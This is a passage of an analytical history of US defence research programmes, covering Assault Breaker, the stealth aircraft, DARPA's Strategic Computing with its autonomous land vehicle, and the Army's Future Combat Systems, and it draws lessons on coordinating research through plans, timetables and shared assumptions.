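In February 1981 GAO had already warned that the Pentagon still had to work out how the Army and Air Force would manage the system together. Joint management turned out to be the larger problem. The Army would depend on an Air Force radar to find its targets, and the Air Force would have to help the Army attack targets that the Air Force preferred to bomb itself. Both services also wanted to protect their spending on other weapons, such as the M1 tank and the F-16 fighter. DARPA could pay firms to build prototypes, but it could not make the services buy the finished weapon. Perry set up committees of senior officers from both services, but they gave no one the authority Schriever had held over Atlas.

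In May 1984 the heads of the two services agreed to share the radar aircraft and develop separate missiles. Grumman won the contract to develop the aircraft, called JSTARS, in 1985 and first flew a full test with the radar in December 1988. Two development aircraft flew 49 missions in the Gulf War and spotted a column of 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the town of Khafji in time for other aircraft to stop it. The Pentagon did not approve full production until 1996, when its testers reported that there was still no proof the aircraft could reach the required altitude.

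The Army began full development of ATACMS in 1986 and fired 32 in the Gulf War, at targets such as air-defence sites, supply depots and bridges. It postponed the anti-tank version, delivered a few from 2002 and cancelled it in 2003. The Air Force chose a stealthy cruise missile, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1994 after its estimated price rose from $728,000 to over $2 million each. That year the Air Force received its Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, which DARPA traces to Skeet. Skeet had hit nothing in the final tests, but it was cheap and aircraft could drop it without waiting for a new missile.

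As of 2003, JSTARS still could not send new target positions to a missile in flight. Each of the two services had taken the parts it could use on its own, without the link between them that was the point of the project.

DARPA's *Assault Breaker* is more favourable, saying that the programme laid the foundation for several weapons that the services fielded "with high success". It lists the Global Hawk drone among them, although Van Atta and colleagues state that drones were not part of the programme. They conclude that the move from demonstration to a working set of weapons "largely failed", because the Soviet threat had mostly gone before the weapons arrived. DARPA paid for their study and many of the people they interviewed had run the programme, so their criticism is more credible than their praise would be.

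### A competitor nobody had invited

The stealth project also started in Moore's office but took a different course. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official responsible for air warfare, suggested to Moore a combat aircraft that enemies could hardly detect and that needed no fleet of escorts. Myers called it "Harvey", after the invisible rabbit in a play. Soon afterwards Perry's predecessor, Malcolm Currie, complained that Pentagon research was not innovative enough and asked for radical ideas, so Moore put forward Myers's aircraft.

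DARPA recounts that it asked five aircraft companies how faint a plane's radar echo would have to be to escape detection, and whether they could build such a plane. By January 1975 it had chosen McDonnell Douglas and Northrop to work on designs. It had not asked Lockheed, which no longer seemed active in fighters. Lockheed had spent years reducing the radar echo of spy planes for the CIA, but the work was so secret that DARPA did not know about it.

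Russ Daniels of Lockheed heard about the project while visiting Myers. Lockheed got permission from the CIA to show its results to DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, and asked to join. It was too late for a funded contract, so Lockheed offered to work unpaid, which also meant that it would not have to share the rights to its technology. After much deliberation, Heilmeier agreed. This account comes from Van Atta and colleagues, who interviewed Heilmeier and Moore. In DARPA's account, Lockheed received a $1 contract. In both accounts, DARPA had not invited Lockheed.

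Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, then found a 1966 paper by the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which the US Air Force had recently translated. The paper contained formulas for the radar echo from certain simple shapes. Overholser saw that a computer could predict the echo of an entire aircraft if it was made only of such shapes. Lockheed had a working program in less than six weeks and could use it to design the aircraft as well as to check it.

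McDonnell Douglas was the first to work out how faint an aircraft's radar echo had to be to avoid detection. The radar firm Hughes confirmed the figures, and DARPA made them a measurable goal for all the firms, leaving them to choose the shape and materials. Lockheed and Northrop both met the goal, and Lockheed won in April 1976 after the firms tested large models on a pole. The F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey* says that Lockheed had to build a new pole because the old one reflected more radar than the model did. It adds that Lockheed's competition had no program for predicting the echo. That may be too simple, since Northrop started with more comprehensive prediction methods than Lockheed.

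DARPA did not want to lose what Northrop had learned, so it kept the team together by giving it work on a stealthy radar aircraft. According to DARPA's *Tacit Blue*, Northrop got this work in 1976 without a competition. The work later contributed to the B-2 bomber, so paying for a second team produced a second weapon as well as insurance, as it had with Titan.

The Air Force was reluctant to support the proposed aircraft, which was slow, manoeuvred poorly and could fly only at night. It also wanted its money for the F-16. Pioneers of Stealth, a history by participants, reports that General Alton Slay refused to give DARPA $10 million, then changed his mind when his superior favoured the idea. Currie won the Air Force's support by agreeing not to take the money from its existing programmes.

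Lockheed built two small prototypes, called Have Blue, and the first flew on 1 December 1977. Both eventually crashed, but by then they had shown that the design worked. Perry skipped the usual prototype stage for the full-sized aircraft, the F-117A, and chaired a review every two months at which he made the decisions himself. Brown agreed that technology, not money, should limit the programme's pace. Lockheed delivered the first F-117A in 1981, and the type entered service in October 1983.

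The F-117A was in service more than seven years before anyone used JSTARS or ATACMS in war. It needed only one main contractor and one service, and secrecy kept it out of the yearly budget fights. Assault Breaker's demonstration was equally persuasive, and Perry also backed it, but it required the Army and Air Force to change how they worked together.

### A reason for the services to buy

The Army had its own reason to want longer-range weapons. General Donn Starry, who led its Training and Doctrine Command, visited the 1973 battlefields in Israel in May 1977 and applied what he learned there to Europe. He concluded that the Army had to fight the later waves of enemy troops as well as those at the front. This idea became AirLand Battle, a doctrine (an official account of how a force will fight) that called for attacks more than 200 kilometres away. Starry wrote that the concept produced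 requirements for sensors and weapons that could see and hit targets at that distance.

In *Innovating for Great Power Competition*, Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker (2023) treat AirLand Battle as a case of doctrine successfully driving what the services developed and bought. They think it succeeded partly because it suited the services' existing culture. But technology also helped to shape the doctrine. Van Atta and colleagues say that Starry rewrote it around weapons the Army was already buying, such as the M1 tank and the Apache helicopter, and around technologies already in development. The new doctrine then helped to justify buying more of this technology.

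The AirLand Battle doctrine gave both services a reason to attack deep targets, but it did not settle the details, and each service could satisfy it with a weapon of its own. The Army accepted ATACMS, probably because the missile fitted its existing rocket launchers and battalions, so it did not have to give up soldiers or tanks to make room for it. General William Creech, who led the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, supported the shared radar, but the Air Force did not want the Army's kind of missile.

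### Crediting the strategy afterwards

After the Gulf War, it was easy to see this work as one plan. Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Brown, Perry and the Pentagon analyst Andrew Marshall as its architects, and wrote that the resulting weapons had made victory "inevitable". War on the Rocks, a defence website that quotes him, notes that the idea of an "offset strategy" had attracted relatively little attention.

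Work on precision weapons and stealth began before Brown and Perry took office in 1977. American aircraft were already using laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* treats the destruction of the Thanh Hoa Bridge in 1972 as a milestone for precision weapons. Pave Mover grew out of an earlier radar project, and Lockheed won the stealth competition in 1976. The second volume of the DARPA history mistakenly has Perry ordering work on smart submunitions in 1975 and consulting the Air Force about the stealth finalists in 1976. The first volume correctly says that he succeeded Currie in 1977.

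Some of the strategy's apparent coherence was also added in hindsight. Van Atta and colleagues say that Brown and Perry named the strategy, but their source is a 1994 magazine article. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the approach "didn't headline speeches" at the time and spanned four presidencies. People began to call it the "second offset" when Pentagon officials wanted a precedent for a third offset strategy.

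A strategy can guide only the firms that know about it. The firms that built Assault Breaker worked under contract to DARPA, so they did not have to infer from speeches what the Pentagon wanted. The stealth aircraft was secret, so no public strategy could have led Lockheed to it. DARPA itself did not know about Lockheed's work, which shows that secrecy can also keep a customer from picking the right competitors.

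The Gulf War did not test the whole strategy either. More than 90% of the bombs dropped were unguided, and aircraft failed to find and destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missiles despite a huge number of flights. Perry said he was thankful that the strategy had never faced its real test, against the Soviet Union, and according to War on the Rocks, it is unclear whether the strategy would have stopped an attack. The strategy may still have worked without a war, because weapons that the Americans had only demonstrated could have made an attack look riskier. Soviet forces practised ways of countering the new weapons, and late in the Cold War some Soviet planners recommended pausing arms purchases until they had an answer. However, it is hard to separate the effect of the weapons from everything else that was changing in the Soviet Union.

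Brown and Perry still deserve considerable credit, mostly for their decisions about money and priorities. People who worked on defence research in the early 1970s recalled that funding was spread too thinly across too many projects. Between 1977 and 1981 DARPA's budget nearly doubled, and Perry focused attention on a few projects he thought would multiply the strength of NATO's forces. The Air Force had doubts about the stealth aircraft, and without Perry it might well have remained a prototype.

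Perry's support was not always enough to get a new system into service. In 1978 Lockheed proposed a stealthy ship, later named Sea Shadow, and Perry ordered the Navy to pay for its development. He told the Navy's top admiral that the only question was whether the Navy would take part. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects and had an interest in praising the ship, reported that Navy aircraft made 57 passes on a typical night of testing and detected it twice. The Navy used some of the technology to make its destroyers harder to detect, but never brought the ship into the fleet.

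## Strategic Computing, DARPA's plan for military AI, 1983 to 1993

Assault Breaker mostly combined existing technologies. In 1983 DARPA began a harder programme, Strategic Computing, with a single plan for several technologies that nobody had yet invented and that would have to fit together as they appeared. The goal was "machine intelligence", meaning computers that could see, understand speech and reason well enough to be useful in war.

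*Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's published plan, arranged the research in layers. The bottom layer contained networks, shared equipment and a service for making experimental chips. Faster chips came next, followed by new computer designs, especially parallel computers, in which many processors work on one problem at once. The layer above contained general abilities such as vision, speech recognition, understanding ordinary language, and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). The top layer contained three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

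DARPA expected these applications to "pull" the research beneath them. It wanted the vehicle, for example, to cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would travel nearly 17 metres a second, so it would have to interpret each new picture in a fraction of a second. DARPA estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. A computer designer could work out from these figures how fast a parallel machine had to be, and a chip designer could work out how small its parts had to be and how little power they could use.

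Each layer's results would then feed into the layer above. DARPA set a timetable for each layer and coordinated them so that, on paper, the new computers would be ready when the vision software needed them, and the software when the vehicle needed it.

DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, for a total of about $600 million over the first five years. Industry would build the applications and universities would supply much of the AI. All the participants had contracts, which gave them more reason to follow the plan than readers of a priority list have, though they kept considerable freedom in how they did the work.

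### The dispute between Kahn and Cooper

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had the original idea for the programme, and Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, had to get the money for it. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a disagreement between them that the programme never resolved. DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its funding before the book was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its records. They were free to write a critical history and did so.

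Kahn wanted to build up what he called the technology base, meaning chips, computers and general AI abilities. He was sure military uses would follow, but thought nobody could predict what they would be or when they would arrive. He compared asking for such predictions to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Polanyi had argued much the same about science.

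Cooper thought the term "technology base" would mean little to Congress. He wanted named applications with dates, so that Congress would know what it was buying and DARPA could tell whether the work was on course. Kahn and his colleagues objected that this approach suited projects like Apollo, Polaris and Atlas, where the engineers knew from the start what they were building.

Each man had an interest in his own position. Kahn's office had supported a few favoured universities for years, and Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described Kahn as the agent in Washington for the researchers there. Money without fixed deliverables suited those researchers. Cooper needed a programme he could sell, and Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* points out that he was better at selling it partly because he was willing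 to name applications.

In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly arrived computer scientist, rewrite the plan. Kahn disliked the result but agreed to supply the timetables Cooper still wanted, on condition that the document named no authors. He asked specialists across the country to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years, and DARPA turned their answers into charts. The plan included a warning not to treat the charts as a closed PERT chart, the kind the Navy had made famous with Polaris.

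The published plan therefore contained both Kahn's layers and Cooper's dates. Roland and Shiman consider the two incompatible. The difference would matter most when some piece of research ran late. On Kahn's view, DARPA should fund whatever was going well and see what uses that allowed, while on Cooper's it should spend more on the late research because an application depended on it. The plan did not specify which to do, and Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left within months of one another in 1985.

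### The vehicle near Denver

Clint Kelly managed the Autonomous Land Vehicle project. He wanted to push the researchers hard, so he asked specialists in computer vision what they could achieve and by when, then raised their figures by about 20%. After they protested, he accepted a schedule that they still thought was too hard, though he considered it too easy.

In August 1984 DARPA awarded the aerospace firm Martin Marietta $10.6 million over 42 months to build the vehicle and combine the parts that others supplied. The firm had experience with remotely operated vehicles and a good test site near Denver. DARPA did not expect it to be at the forefront of AI, since others were supposed to provide that knowledge. Shapiro, in *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, recalls helping at the last minute with a 300-page proposal for the project that described the company's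 capabilities and management plan but no technical approach.

The University of Maryland was to provide vision software for the first demonstration. Another DARPA manager, Ronald Ohlander, hired a larger set of universities and firms to develop better methods for the vehicle to use in later ones. These groups started after the vehicle project, receiving their contracts from January 1985 until well into 1986. DARPA had also added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Martin could not wait for research that had barely begun, so it bought most of its parts off the shelf.

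The vehicle was a ten-foot-high box on eight wheels with a video camera at the front. In May 1985 it followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It steered by vision for 870 metres and by estimating its position for the rest, which the rules allowed. In November it passed a harder test, in which it steered by vision alone, took a sharp bend and drove at 10 kilometres an hour on the straight stretches.

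Detecting the road was much harder than anyone had expected. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the tarmac, which made its edge hard to find, and in autumn the low sun reflected off polished pebbles in the surface. Maryland's first program worked only in the laboratory. The second worked only on flat ground, and the third handled hills but not bends. A fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

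DARPA had designed the layers for this situation. A faster parallel computer from a lower layer could have run the fourth program, but Martin did not receive Warp, a parallel machine from Carnegie Mellon, until the summer of 1987. Before that, it had to pass each demonstration with the equipment it had, and its engineers chose software that would do so even if it was useful for little else. One company's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not even test it in a car park.

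DARPA had also intended the vision researchers to try their ideas on the vehicle. But Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration and had little time for anyone else's experiments. Martin's computers also did not use the researchers' standard operating system.

The arrangement did improve. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon supplied software for planning routes and detecting obstacles, and Martin rebuilt the vehicle's own software to make its parts easier to exchange. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes had the vehicle drive itself across open country, around gullies and bushes, along a route it had chosen from a digital map. Roland and Shiman say no autonomous vehicle had done this before. That November the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, 4 more than the target, and steered around plastic dustbins.

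The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". He said the firm spent much of its time looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. Kanade's university was building a rival vehicle, so he was not neutral, but the history of the project supports his criticism. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers wanted to use.

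The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed alone would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for such a vehicle and had contributed little to the project. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

The Navy's system was better received because its users were involved from early on. Developers installed it at Pacific Fleet headquarters, fed it the same data the staff received, and changed it as officers tried it out. By 1987 one of its expert systems, which tracked ships' readiness, could do in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. DARPA later cancelled the pilot's assistant after it had produced some useful components.

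### Carnegie Mellon's van

Ohlander had doubted from the start that Martin would have time for experiments, so he also paid for vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. FreakTakes' *An Interview with Chuck Thorpe* attributes his decision to Martin not caring enough about testing new methods. That seems a little harsh on the firm's engineers, who had to give a public demonstration every few months.

In 1985 Carnegie Mellon proposed to equip two vans for less than $1.2 million. That price covered the vans but not the research done in them, so it is not directly comparable with Martin's $13 million. Budget cuts left Carnegie Mellon with one van, called Navlab, which carried its own computers and the graduate students who programmed them. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. The students could try a risky idea, see it fail and change it the same day, without reporters or members of Congress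 watching.

The university succeeded while working toward a practical goal as firm as Martin's, though it could miss a date without embarrassing DARPA. In Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* (2024), Chuck Thorpe, who managed the project, recalls his superior telling him that papers and awards did not matter: "That vehicle has to move down the road." Students had to choose thesis topics that improved some part of the vehicle. When a part was especially risky, Thorpe might put several students on it, which is parallel development on a small scale.

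In 1988 a student, Dean Pomerleau, built a steering system around a neural network, a program that learns from examples. In 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle drove across the United States with the computer in control for 98.5% of the way. This account comes from Good Science Project, which chose a success to promote research organisations of this kind. Still, the example raises doubts about the 1983 plan, because the programme had discounted neural networks.

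Carnegie Mellon was much less successful at combining other people's work. Ohlander had asked it to collect the best vision software from all his contractors, combine it into one working system and pass that on to Martin. But the contractors used different computers and programming languages, and most of their software had never left the laboratory, so Thorpe's group found it easier to write its own. Ohlander's successor considered making further funding depend on cooperation, but decided against it. Carnegie Mellon could not combine the software even though it had money specifically for that purpose and did not have to prepare Martin's demonstrations.

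### Other gaps between the layers

The same thing happened with expert systems. DARPA hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to produce a general-purpose expert system that builders of any application could fill with their own rules. Both made progress on individual features, but neither could combine them all in one product. Teknowledge had also written its system in LISP, the favourite language of AI researchers, while General Motors, one of its main corporate investors, wanted its expert systems in C. DARPA's second contract did not let the company spend money on translating it. The people building the applications ended up writing expert systems for their own tasks.

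Budgets and politics widened the gaps. In 1984 DARPA handed over its work on gallium arsenide chips, an important part of the bottom layer, to President Reagan's missile defence programme. Cuts in 1986 and 1987 delayed the parallel computers planned for the applications. Managers changed often, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long.

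So much went wrong that it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the plan. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. Carnegie Mellon's experience supports this, since a capable group with few of Martin's handicaps still needed until 1995 to drive long distances on roads. Better management could probably have got the existing parts to work together sooner, but it could not have produced a vehicle that crossed rough country at 60 kilometres an hour.

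### Computers, tools and trained people

Defenders of the programme can point to much that it produced. By DARPA's accounts, it spent just over $1 billion, in addition to what the agency already spent on computing research. Some of this paid for the Connection Machine, which had tens of thousands of simple processors and helped to show that parallel computers on that scale could do practical work. DARPA placed at least sixteen of the second model with research groups. Carnegie Mellon and Intel turned Warp into a set of single-chip processors. University students could submit chip designs and get working chips back through a service that Kahn had started before the programme. DARPA estimated in 1988 that it had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees.

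The programme also had military benefits. Software for planning the movement of supplies, added after 1983, reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI in the programme. Roland and Shiman report this claim without endorsing it, and an agency has an incentive to repeat such a claim.

These results are good evidence that the money wasn't wasted. They are much weaker evidence for coordinating research through layers and dates, because nearly all of them are separate components that were useful by themselves. Kahn could have funded most of them without promising the Army a vehicle. Roland and Shiman judge that the programme spent its money about as well as any government research programme, but they describe it as a source of money for the technology base rather than the coordinated effort DARPA had announced.

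Cooper would no doubt have replied that there would have been no money without the vehicle, and he may well have been right. The most certain benefit of the timetable was political, as it was with the Polaris charts.

### Putting dates on research

A timetable can coordinate work when people know roughly how long each piece will take. Suppose instead that a vehicle needs four research advances, each with an independent 70% chance of arriving on time. The chance that all four are ready is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. An engineer who has to demonstrate the vehicle on a fixed date will therefore design it around existing technology, and the vehicle may be unable to use an advance when it arrives. A deadline meant to speed up the research thus gives the vehicle project, the main customer for that research, a reason not to use the results.

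DARPA guessed poorly which fields would be delayed, so it could not allow for the delays. In 1983 vision and expert systems looked like the most promising parts of AI, but they became the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition looked much riskier because DARPA had stopped funding it in the 1970s for lack of progress, yet it met its target of recognising 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. Dates can work in research, and the chip industry later kept to a shared roadmap for years, but Strategic Computing needed several uncertain fields to progress on schedule at once.

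Stephen Squires, who managed the research on computer designs, found a way to plan without predicting discoveries. He gave small sums to many early ideas, and larger sums to those that had worked and looked likely to work on a bigger scale. Roland and Shiman think this was arguably the most successful of the programme's management schemes. The method also favoured whatever was advancing fastest, which by the late 1980s was raw computing speed. DARPA gradually moved its effort from machine intelligence to "high performance computing", without announcing that it had given up the original goal. Congress's auditors noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not ask DARPA to account for it.

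## Future Combat Systems, an army designed as one system, 2003 to 2009

Most of what Strategic Computing produced was useful even though its parts were never integrated. The parts of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, which entered full development in 2003, depended on one another much more. The Army wanted to design all the equipment of a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, as one system, and planned to buy 15 sets. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) calls it the largest and most ambitious purchase the Army had ever planned. The Army commissioned the study after the programme failed, and gave RAND access to internal documents and many of the people involved.

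The programme grew out of the US Army's embarrassment in 1999. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days that year without sending any US Army unit into combat, and critics complained that the Army had taken too long to reach neighbouring Albania. That October the Army's new chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, promised an army that could put a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours and five divisions within 30 days.

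### Information in place of armour

An M1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, too much for the Army to fly a brigade of them anywhere in four days. Shinseki's planners wanted vehicles of less than 20 tons that would fit inside a C-130, a transport aircraft that can land on rough airstrips. A vehicle that light cannot carry much armour, so its crew would have to avoid being hit. Drones, ground sensors and vehicles would use a wireless network to share what they detected, so that soldiers could find the enemy first and destroy him from a distance. The full design had 18 systems besides the network: eight kinds of crewed vehicle, four kinds of drone, three kinds of ground robot, a missile launcher, a smart munition and a set of ground sensors.

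To arrive within 96 hours, the Army planned to fly its vehicles in on the C-130, which limited their weight. The weight limit meant thin armour, so the vehicles depended on a network that had to work nearly all the time. If the Army did not need to arrive in 96 hours, it would be giving up heavier armour for little benefit.

RAND found hardly any support for that first step. Several former officials recalled that nobody had validated the 96-hour figure before or just after Shinseki announced it. Larger transports alone could not meet it because too few airfields could handle them, so the C-130 looked essential. But when the Army compared sending C-130-sized vehicles from Washington state to Afghanistan by air and by sea, the sea route was significantly faster.

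In wargames during the 1990s, planners imagined hundreds of giant vertical-lift aircraft carrying armoured vehicles behind enemy lines. No such aircraft existed, so they used the C-130's capacity as a placeholder. The Army dropped the new aircraft from its long-term spending plan in October 2002 but kept the weight limit. RAND thinks the Army also misread the wargames, which were good for finding problems with a concept but which some sponsors treated as proof that the concept worked.

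### More than 550 requirements

In 2000 the firms still had a lot of freedom. DARPA, which ran the early phase with the Army, set only two fixed rules for the four competing teams of contractors. Vehicles had to fit in a C-130 transport aircraft and weigh no more than 20 tons. One team proposed three families of vehicles, weighing 16, 9 and 6 tons. The Army planned detailed work on two designs in parallel until 2006. In September 2001 it brought the start of full development forward to 2003, and the following March DARPA chose a single team, led by Boeing and the engineering firm SAIC.

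A new Army group at Fort Knox, with members from 12 of the Army's schools and centres, then had to turn the concept into requirements. RAND praises the group's description of how the brigade would fight as a whole. The requirements were less successful, because the group mostly copied in what each school asked for, since the schools knew their own equipment best. The group produced 7 top-level requirements, 26 critical ones beneath them, and more than 500 others, most of them about individual systems.

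The replacement for the tank, for example, had to run silently on batteries for eight hours, protect its crew from chemical weapons for six hours without masks, withstand the initial effects of a nuclear explosion and make at least 4.1 gallons of water a day for each soldier. Any one of these requirements might have been reasonable, but engineers soon found that they could not fit them all into a vehicle that a C-130 could carry. Designing a brigade as one system lets one part do a job for another, so a vehicle can do without a sensor if a drone carries it. Requirements this detailed ruled out many such substitutions.

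The group wrote its first full draft of the requirements in about four months and relied on DARPA to check whether they were technically feasible, but DARPA had neither the time nor the right staff. Some engineers therefore began designing equipment before they knew what it had to do, and had to revise their designs later.

Another weakness of the network was its dependence on two communications programmes under separate management. The requirements named both, which discouraged anyone from looking for alternatives. The specification for one of the radios did not cover the temperatures engineers expected inside the vehicles. For several years, the managers of the two programmes restricted their engineers from talking to colleagues on Future Combat Systems, to keep news of technical problems from spreading.

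Small corrections were also slow. The Army required all ammunition for the brigade to survive the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Ammunition engineers considered this impractical, but they did not get an exception until 2009, six years after the Army set the requirement.

### Boeing and SAIC as lead systems integrator

According to Nextgov's *Army, FCS integrator relationship troubles GAO* (2007), the Army argued that it lacked the staff and expertise to manage all this, so it made Boeing and SAIC its "lead systems integrator". The Army told them what abilities it wanted. Defense Industry Daily's *FCS Rolls on, Boeing Receives Another $219M* explains that they managed the requirements, development work and contracts needed to provide them. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) describes this as a wider role than a typical prime contractor has. Ramo-Wooldridge had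 filled a similar gap for the Air Force in the 1950s, but the Air Force had held the other firms' contracts itself.

Washington Technology's *Boeing, SAIC win Future Combat Systems work* (2003) reported that the development contract was worth $14.9 billion. Boeing (2003) announced that by August of that year the integrator had chosen 21 partner companies, which had named more than 100 further firms. The Army could veto the integrator's choices, and Army officials jointly led the teams that supervised the work.

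Because the Army and the integrator shared decisions, it was hard to hold the integrator responsible for the results. Part of the integrator's fee depended on performance, but RAND found that the Army could hardly withhold any of that part, because Boeing could always point to some government action that had contributed to a problem. GAO's auditors also worried that the Army would supervise the integrator less well if it depended on the integrator's workforce. But RAND credited the integrator with bringing in good people and placing contracts quickly. The integrator also warned the Army, early and correctly, about the weight of the vehicles.

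### Nineteen tons

The Army eventually set the limit for each vehicle at 19 tons, or 38,000 pounds. The military's transport engineers had calculated in June 2002 that a C-130 making an assault landing, with the added armour and reserve fuel normal in combat, could carry no more than 34,000 pounds. In August they pointed out that Army combat vehicles usually gain weight in service, and advised planning for 25% growth. If a vehicle that started at 38,000 pounds grew by half that much, a C-130 could carry it only 30 nautical miles in ideal conditions, and if it grew by the full 25%, the aircraft could not carry it at all.

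In September 2002 the integrator recommended a vehicle weight limit of 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on how far away the aircraft could refuel. In April 2003, less than a month before the programme entered full development, the transport engineers reported that the contractors' lowest estimate was 22.5 tons, even with the vehicles partly dismantled.

The Army went ahead anyway. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who had managed the programme, said in 2009 that the vehicle "was never meant to fly inside of a C-130", and that the limit was there to keep its weight down. Other officials said much the same. But all four versions of the Army's operating plan listed C-130 transport as a key assumption, and some of the officers who would use the vehicles insisted they needed it. A deliberately impossible target is a poor basis for a plan that everyone else uses to work out what to build, though it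 may spur on one team of engineers.

Army and industry teams also found a problem with trading armour for information before anyone built a vehicle. Their modelling showed that the network would always fail in at least some situations. The officers writing the requirements therefore asked for more armour, which pushed the vehicles well over the 19-ton limit. By then the limit was part of the Army's plan for how the brigade would travel and fight, and the chief of staff had set it, so nobody below him could easily relax it.

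### Roadside bombs

In Iraq and Afghanistan the enemy hid among civilians and attacked with roadside bombs. A sensor that can pick out a tank in open country cannot tell which person in a street intends to plant a bomb. In comments attached to the 2005 version of the requirements, the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that the Army still seemed to assume that a force able to find mechanised troops could find insurgents too. The group at Fort Knox replied that its requirements did not assume the network would identify every threat.

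Army planners had foreseen this kind of enemy. Their 2002 plan described fighters who would mix with the local population and ambush American troops at close range. The planners assumed, without showing how, that a force designed to defeat a modern army could also handle weaker opponents. Meanwhile, the Pentagon spent $25 billion on heavily armoured trucks to protect soldiers from bombs. RAND concluded that no intelligence the Army could then gather would substitute for physical protection.

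### Fourteen billion dollars

The Army restructured the programme twice:

| | 2003 plan | 2005 plan | 2007 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, besides the network | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Cost in 2003 dollars | $77.8 billion | $120.2 billion | $113.2 billion |
| First battalion ready | December 2010 | December 2014 | August 2015 |
| Last of 15 brigades equipped | about 2017 | about 2023 | 2028 |

In testimony to Congress in 2007, GAO put the total investment at more than $200 billion. The Army estimated that one brigade's equipment would cost $8 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing heavy brigade.

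Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles. He said their design, which relied on better information to make up for thinner armour, did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected to the integrator's fees. The Pentagon formally ended the programme on 23 June, after spending about $14 billion.

The Army tried to save parts of the program. It planned to give infantry brigades a package containing the missile launcher, a small drone, a small robot, two kinds of ground sensor and some of the communications equipment. When RAND reported in 2012, only a few of these were still in development.

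The lighter armoured vehicle that Shinseki ordered for use until Future Combat Systems was ready did much better than that programme. The Army based the vehicle, called Stryker, on an existing Canadian design. It was under contract by November 2000 and in Iraq three years later.

### How much was the Army's fault

Defenders of the programme can say that it never had a fair chance. Congress cut its budget for several years, and the wars competed for the same money. When the Army dropped four systems in 2007, its acquisition chief, Claude Bolton, wrote that the cuts were "strictly budget driven" and not a response to poor work by the contractors. From 2004 the Army also wanted early versions of the equipment for troops already at war, which took time from the people designing the brigade.

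The cost increase is also weaker evidence against the programme than it looks, because the Army was buying more, not just paying more for the same thing. The programme office attributed 90% to 95% of the increase between 2003 and 2005 to changes the Army had made, such as restoring systems it had earlier deferred.

These points are fair but explain only part of what happened. The changes in 2007 delayed the main milestones by five to eight months, whereas the Army's own restructuring had already delayed them by about four years. The Army's first cost estimate was probably also too low, since independent estimators at the Pentagon had put development at $24.8 billion in April 2003, a month before the Army's plan put it at $18.1 billion. Above all, the warnings about weight came before roadside bombs became a major problem, and more money would not have increased the weight a C-130 could carry.

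RAND concludes that the Army's intent was "largely correct" and that the execution was at fault. That seems too generous, because RAND's own evidence shows that the Army had strong reasons to doubt this particular concept before full development began. Planning for a whole brigade may well be sensible in general, and most of the officials RAND interviewed thought so.

### One error in every part

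Deriving every project from one concept changes the risk of a research portfolio, even if each project is as promising as before. Suppose an army pays for five projects. Each has an 80% chance of working and relies on an assumption that has a 70% chance of being right. A project is useful only if it works and its assumption is right, so each has a 56% chance of being useful (0.8 × 0.7), and on average 2.8 of the five will be.

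If the five projects rest on five separate assumptions, the chance that all of them turn out useless is 0.44⁵, or less than 2%. If they all rest on the same assumption, that chance is just over 30%, because one error can make them all useless. Hiring more firms does not help if they share the assumption. Well over a hundred companies worked on Future Combat Systems, but those designing the vehicles all had to meet the same weight limit, much as the mistaken planner in the two-firm example sent both firms to the worse approach.

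A shared assumption is better, however, when the projects are worth having only as a set. The chance that all five are useful is 23% if they share an assumption (0.7 × 0.8⁵), but about 6% if each depends on its own (0.56⁵). A single concept was therefore the right choice for Atlas. It can also be right for a brigade, provided someone tests the shared assumption before hundreds of requirements depend on it.

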